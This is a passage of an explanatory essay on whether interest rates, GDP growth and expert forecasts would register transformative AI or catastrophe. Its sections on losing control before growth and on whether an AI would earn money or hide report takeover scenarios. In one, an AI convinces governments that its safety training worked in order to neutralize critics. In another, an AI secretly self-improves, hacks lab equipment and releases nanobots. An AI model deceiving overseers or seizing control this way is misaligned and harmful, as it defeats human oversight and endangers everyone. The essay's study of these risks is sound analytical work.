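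To look for the cause of the rise, Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four daily estimates of the rate over the three days around each of 26 dates when companies released important AI models. The changes add up to a fall of between 0.23 and 0.35 points, whereas they should add up to an increase if news about AI were raising the rate. News about government budgets accounts for about a fifth of the overall rise, and meetings of the US central bank account for none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle, though they acknowledge that they may have chosen the wrong dates. Beliefs about AI could also change gradually between releases.

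Andrews and Farboodi found a similar fall around 30 AI releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Returns on US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

Investors therefore do seem to react to AI, but in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues predict. In a simple version of the standard model, the average release led investors to lower either their forecast of consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. The second reading is hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the reductions would add up to almost three points. Unless other news offset them,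 investors in 2022 would have had to think the yearly chance was at least 3%, which would have added about three points to real interest rates that were then below 2%.

Andrews and Farboodi describe other explanations that do not require pessimism about growth. The gains from AI might go to rich households that save a lot, or investors might expect AI to improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Their data can't settle which explanation is right.

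The Stanford lab's latest reading of the 10-year real interest rate is elevated but still near its historical range, and far below the 31% that would accompany a confident expectation of explosive growth. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

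### Objections to reading interest rates this way

The argument depends on a link between expected growth and interest rates, and Chow and colleagues offer some evidence for it. They compared forecasts of growth over the next ten years with real interest rates in dozens of countries, and found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, the interest rate typically rose by about half a point. If that held for much larger changes, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise interest rates by about 15 points, which would be easy to see. However, changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in interest rate changes, so smaller movements in interest rates usually have other causes. Earlier studies, which mostly used short-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or even negative relationship.

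There is much less evidence about extinction. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how interest rates respond to it, so they rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But people who expect their children to outlive them can still save for those children. Extinction would remove that reason to save, so the response to it could be stronger. It could also be weaker, if people find extinction too remote or unpleasant to plan for.

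Faster growth does not raise interest rates in every model. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe bonds falls to almost zero. The model has several kinds of households instead of one average household, so the people who buy safe bonds need not be the people who gain from the growth. Chow and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection. They replied that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit people widely. The second claim is doubtful because labor's share of income falls toward zero in most models of full automation.

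Inequality could also raise interest rates rather than lower them. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households compete for wealth before AI arrives because it will give them a strategic advantage later, and this competition could push rates up well before any breakthrough. Two models of unequal gains from AI thus give opposite predictions, which is a good reason not to infer too much from a small change in rates.

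New goods also make interest rates harder to interpret. If AI keeps inventing things people want, an extra dollar could remain just as valuable to them however rich they become, and expected growth would not raise interest rates. Fear of extinction still would, so a high rate would be stronger evidence of that fear than it would otherwise be. The blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related complaint, that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

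Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates, because people who don't know how they will fare save more as a precaution. In Chow and colleagues' formula with a risk aversion of 1, the interest rate falls by half the variance of growth, so a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would lower it by two points.

Finally, investors might be wrong. Chow and colleagues estimated that if real rates ought to be three percentage points higher, traders could gain about $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds, and they doubt that professionals would pass up so much money. This argument is strong when the expected change is a boom but weaker when it is extinction, since a trader who bets on rising rates then gains only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the money. People who fear extinction could instead borrow and spend now, but few can borrow large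 sums for 30 years without collateral.

### The long record of growth

Interest rates on inflation-linked bonds go back only a few decades, while estimates of growth cover all of human history. Trammell and Korinek note that population grew faster than exponentially over the past million years, and they cite David Roodman's work for the view that this growth was roughly hyperbolic. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. All the doublings would be finished within 2,000 years, when the formula gives an infinite population, so no real population could follow this path to the end.

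The historical record is good evidence that growth can accelerate and that the steady 2% per person of the last century and a half is not fixed, but it is poor evidence about when growth might accelerate again. In Davidson's figures, world growth took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and about 500 more years to reach 3%. If the pattern had continued, the next tenfold rise would have taken about 50 years, and growth would have reached 30% in the 1950s. Growth leveled off instead, and the idea that AI could restart the acceleration comes from the growth models rather than from the historical trend.

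The same record provides very little evidence about the risk of extinction, because only survivors can compile it. If 1,000 planets each had a civilization that faced a 1% risk of extinction every year, about 450 of the civilizations would remain after 80 years, which is roughly the time since people built the first nuclear weapons. Historians on each of those 450 planets would find an unbroken record of survival, just as they would on a planet that had never been in danger.

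Philosophers disagree about how much a civilization's own survival should count as evidence that it is safe. Even if it counts in full, 80 years of survival is only about twice as likely with no risk as with a 1% yearly risk. Smaller disasters such as the Black Death appear in the record because people elsewhere lived to write about them. These disasters show that output can recover after a terrible loss, but not how likely a disaster without survivors is, especially one caused by a technology that didn't exist for most of the period.

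## Scenarios and expert forecasts of rapid change

Neither statistics nor interest rates can show whether rapid change is coming, so much of the debate relies on judgment. Some people write scenarios, and others estimate probabilities. Both methods can include disasters that growth figures would miss, but most published forecasts cover only growth or what AI will be able to do.

### Losing control before growth picks up

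In a 2020 essay on GDP as a measure of AI progress, Kokotajlo argues that people could lose control of AI before the economy speeds up. Kokotajlo thought that nothing except AI was likely to accelerate world growth within about twenty years, so faster growth would be an effect of better AI. The loss of human control, which Kokotajlo calls the point of no return, would be another effect. Each would require AI with certain abilities and would follow after some delay, so the two would arrive together only if both the abilities and the delays happened to match. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects that.

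Suppose that in 2030 AI becomes able to speed up growth, and in 2032 it becomes able to take control. If new products take five years to spread through the economy but a takeover takes only one, people lose control in 2033, two years before growth picks up.

One reason to expect such a difference in delays is that companies that want to raise output have to design products, build factories and compete with established businesses, while an AI that wanted control might only have to neutralize its opponents. In 2020 those opponents were a small group of researchers and bloggers. The AI could neutralize them by convincing governments that its safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Kokotajlo expects that many respected people would already be saying so.

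Other scenarios on Kokotajlo's list don't require an AI with plans of its own. Rival governments might keep their best AI secret, so the economy never benefits from it. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on safety measures. Someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe, which could be easier than using it to speed up the world economy.

Kokotajlo says that having several such scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen first. This is true only to the extent that each is plausible, and a long list of vivid stories can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. There are also far more ways for AI to be useful than to end human control, which suggests that growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, to accelerate growth, and that by then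 it might well have the skills for at least one kind of takeover. This reply makes the order of events uncertain, which is all he argues in the essay, although he later wrote that the point of no return will probably come first.

The European conquests are the essay's main historical comparison. In the year 1000, nobody could have known whether European or Asian powers would dominate the world, but the answer was fairly clear by 1700, about 150 years before growth picked up. If a transition to advanced AI resembled this period but went 10 to 100 times faster, the 150 years would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years. Kokotajlo admits that other analogies might fit better. Perhaps computers and the internet correspond to the sailing ships and AI to the steam engine, in which case the conquest is already under way.

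### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, has argued that the economy should speed up before anyone can build AI that could overpower humanity, because companies should be able to build slightly weaker but still extremely useful AI first. His test for such a "slow takeoff" is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year.

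| Year | Growth in a slow takeoff | Growth in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 20% | 3% |
| 4 | 25% | 3% |
| 5 | 30% | 10% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

From year 2 to year 5, output more than doubles in the first case (1.10 × 1.20 × 1.25 × 1.30 ≈ 2.1) but rises by only 20% in the second.

When Christiano and Kokotajlo discussed the essay, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. This was partly because he expected AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could put each generation to use before a much better one appeared. This answers Kokotajlo's point about delays well for software, but less well for products that require companies to build robots and factories.

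Kokotajlo's main objection is that the test doesn't measure what would make a slow takeoff safer. People would be safer if they saw small failures they could learn from before the point of no return, if many of them were worried, and if several projects had different kinds of AI. A four-year doubling doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over the country's major computing centers and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to change the economy much but clever enough to neutralize its opponents. Growth then rises gradually, and output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. Christiano's test would classify this as a slow takeoff, even though people lost control before the economy changed.

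The test also gives no result if a disaster destroys the economy before either doubling.

Christiano has since become much more worried about the near future. In a November podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of an AI takeover within the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He also gave about a one-in-three chance that companies would build superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's message as a 50% chance of disaster if development proceeds as fast as possible.

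After three years of growth at the recent pace of about 3%, world output would have to grow by 83% in the fourth year to complete a four-year doubling. So a takeover within the next year would almost certainly happen before the economy passed Christiano's test. His estimate of about 10% for a takeover is also a rough estimate for the order of events Kokotajlo described.

### Whether an AI would earn money or hide

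A commenter on an online forum imagined an AI that secretly improves itself, using too little computing power to matter to the economy. After a month, it breaks into laboratory equipment over the internet and sends a few emails to a biotech company. Nanobots escape a week later and consume all life on Earth within another week. In a second version, the AI sells its services until it earns about half of GDP, then pays people to build the nanobots.

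Freitas's estimates of waste heat imply that the final week is too short, but the comparison doesn't depend on its length. Both versions end in extinction, but only the second includes explosive growth beforehand. Which one happens depends on whether the AI can get what it wants faster and more reliably by earning money or by hiding.

An AI that needed enormous numbers of chips would find it hard to get them without taking part in the economy, because chipmakers would want payment. This supports Christiano's expectation that economic growth would come first. If an AI could do enough damage with the computers it already had, growth would not provide a warning.

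Forum users also asked whether GDP would include gray goo, or paperclips made by an AI whose only goal is to make them. Under the usual accounting rules, goo that nobody controls adds nothing to output, and paperclips count only if a person or organization in the accounts wants them. Users also raised a harder case, in which several kinds of goo trade matter and energy with one another. This resembles Korinek's island of AIs, which could have its own GDP.

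### One project or the whole economy

In a long debate with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project could improve its own software so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many smaller improvements, made by many organizations that trade with each other and copy each other's ideas. He thought growth could still become very fast, but that much of the economy would speed up together.

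World output is a sensible measure of the change Hanson describes, but in Yudkowsky's scenario the winning project might be too small to affect world output until it had already won. Evidence that the whole economy can't grow by 30% a year would therefore count strongly against a fast transition like Hanson's but hardly at all against one like Yudkowsky's.

Erdil and Kokotajlo had a similar disagreement in November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026). They debated whether AI systems could keep improving their own software on a roughly fixed stock of chips, fitting perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of this happening within three years at 10–20% because he considers the evidence for it insufficient. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He thinks it slightly more likely than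 not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects data inefficiency and other weaknesses of current AI to disappear quickly after that.

Both estimates are about what AI can do, and neither refers to GDP, so Kokotajlo's could come true in a year of 3% growth. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he could expect AI to surpass every human expert years before it does most people's jobs.

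### Forecasts of explosive growth

In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in June 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu discussed whether explosive growth would follow once AI could do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance and Clancy 10–20%. Besiroglu also thought there was about an 80% chance that such AI would arrive this century. If his 65% applies whenever it arrives, his estimates imply about a 52% chance that AI will arrive this century and lead to explosive growth.

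Clancy expected many small obstacles, rather than any single one, to prevent explosive growth. Robots might have to learn some jobs as slowly as human apprentices do, and crops would still need time to grow. Rival advertisers or political parties might use AI mainly to cancel out each other's efforts. Besiroglu replied that people could avoid some of these delays by spending more. Engineers could launch dozens of different rocket designs at once, for example, instead of launching one, studying the explosion and trying again a year later.

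Clancy also doubted that anyone could forecast this far beyond experience by reasoning from growth models. If reasoning is too weak for that, AI that supplies a great deal of reasoning may change the world less than many people expect. But AI could also run experiments and operate machines, so its effects would not depend on reasoning alone.

The requirement that growth last a decade matters if a catastrophe is possible. If output grew by 40% a year for six years and an AI system then killed everyone, this would not meet the debate's definition of explosive growth, but it would meet Davidson's.

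In August 2026, Trammell made a much wider forecast of peak growth if people automate the production of everything. His central estimate, based on how fast octopuses can multiply, is a million to ten million times today's rate. The middle half of his distribution runs from ten to a trillion times today's rate. At the upper end of that range, output would multiply about 30 billion-fold in a year.

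Trammell also gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, permanently holds growth to less than ten times today's rate. Adding the lowest quarter of the outcomes under full automation gives

⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ = ½.

There is therefore about a 50% chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate, or roughly 30% a year. But slow growth in this forecast need not mean that little changes. If spending on beaches held growth down, Trammell's imagined ban on renting them would make measured growth explode, even though people would be worse off. Machines could also be multiplying extremely fast while measured growth stayed slow.

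Trammell's forecast has no deadline, but Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider only the next 10–15 years and call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in that period. They suggest 4–5% as a baseline, even though they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They contrast this with the views of people in the industry, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said AI could push growth to 10–15%.

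Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) also reach double-digit growth in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute paper, but only in the most extreme of three scenarios. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth rises to 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the mildest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The scenarios show what different assumptions about AI would imply, so the 15% is not a forecast.

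EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether US output per person will rise at least 15% above its earlier peak in one year by the end of 2033. The blogger Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, or a 20% probability.

| Forecaster | What would count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu, in Clancy and Besiroglu | Ten times past growth for a decade, once AI can do most or all tasks | 65% |
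| Clancy, in the same debate | The same | 10–20% |
| Trammell | Peak growth more than ten times today's, at any time | About 50% |
| Moll and Imas | Growth above 10% within 10–15 years | Extremely unlikely |
| The bet in EconoTimes | US output per person up 15% in a year by the end of 2033 | 20% |
| Erdil, speaking to Patel | Rapid self-improvement of AI software within three years | 10–20% |
| Kokotajlo, in the same discussion | The same | Over 50% |
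| Christiano, speaking to Patel | AI takeover within a year | About 10% |

Only the last row is about harm. A person could agree with Moll and Imas about growth and with Christiano about takeover without contradiction.

### Surveys of economists and AI researchers

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records of prediction, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast US growth under their own expectations about AI and under a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can work in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

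| Group | Median growth forecast for 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

These figures are far below what the models of full automation predict, even though AI in the rapid scenario can do most of what people do. The economists' most common explanation was that earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, took decades to raise productivity. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive.

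The survey provides little information about extreme outcomes. When the researchers combined individual forecasts into a single distribution, they treated any growth above 10% as 10%, so a boom of 12% looks the same as one of 30%. A small chance of disaster can also leave a median almost unchanged. An economist who gave extinction a 5% chance and otherwise expected growth of around 3.5% would still report a median close to 3.5%.

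The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that some economists mentioned existential risk, war or social collapse as threats to growth. Some respondents with the highest growth forecasts doubted that US GDP would still be relevant in a radically changed world. They were unsure whether an economy that expanded into space would count, and some thought the United States might no longer exist.

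Asking about change in general avoids this difficulty. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), about 80% of each group that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned did not expect the world to change much between 2026 and the end of 2030. The 80% is a share of people, not a probability, since someone who expects little change might still see a 30% chance of great change. The same article reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic thought US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions. The economists' median forecasts imply about that level in 2050.

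The largest survey of AI researchers that Karger and colleagues cite, by Katja Grace and others, had 2,778 respondents. Their median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. In response to separate questions about catastrophe, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Economists occasionally show both extremes together. In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of US GDP per person since 1870 with several possible futures. One line continues the past trend and another rises slightly faster because of AI. A third shoots upward as machines end scarcity, and a fourth falls to zero as people go extinct. The bank's economists saw little evidence for giving much weight to either extreme. The chart is useful because it treats extinction as a separate possibility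 from slow growth, but it gives no probabilities. (Strictly speaking, GDP per person would be undefined if there were no people.)

### How a 50% chance becomes 21%

Suppose a forecaster gives rapid change a 50% chance and, if it happens, a 30% chance of being catastrophic. We assume for now that the catastrophe comes without explosive growth first. If the change is not catastrophic, the forecaster gives a 60% chance that it appears in GDP as explosive growth.

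| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No rapid change | 1 − 0.5 | 50% |
| Catastrophe | 0.5 × 0.3 | 15% |
| Rapid change with explosive growth | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 | 21% |
| Rapid change that GDP does not register | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 | 14% |

Two forecasters with identical beliefs might give different probabilities, 50% and 21%, because one was asked about rapid change and the other about explosive growth. They might then argue about the numbers even though they agree about what is likely to happen.

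Forecasters can also agree on the chance of explosive growth but disagree about whether there is any danger. A third forecaster gives rapid change only a 30% chance, sees no risk of catastrophe, and thinks rapid change would show up in GDP 70% of the time. This forecaster gives explosive growth a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7), the same as the first.

The chance of explosive growth also depends on when the catastrophe happens. If half of the catastrophes in the table came after a few years of explosive growth, that chance would rise from 21% to 28.5%, while the risk of catastrophe would stay the same.

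### How far to trust the numbers

All these probabilities are judgments that nobody can check against a long series of similar cases, as weather forecasters can check theirs. Forecasts of AI progress do have a short record, and Todd (2026) reviewed the previous 18 months of it in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. This is a reason to think the 14% chance of rapid progress in the economists' survey, which closed in February 2026, was too low.

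Skill at predicting AI may not carry over to predicting its effects on the world. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The scenario's technical forecasts mostly held up, including the development of chatbots into agents, but most of its political and cultural forecasts did not. Growth and takeover both depend heavily on politics, so Kokotajlo's record on AI capabilities only modestly supports his views about either.

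The rules for settling a forecast can also count a catastrophe as an economic boom. The bet on US output per person excludes rebounds from recessions, but not increases caused by a fall in population. If a plague killed 30% of Americans and total output fell by only 15%, output per person would rise by 21% (0.85 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.21), and whoever had bet on a boom would win.
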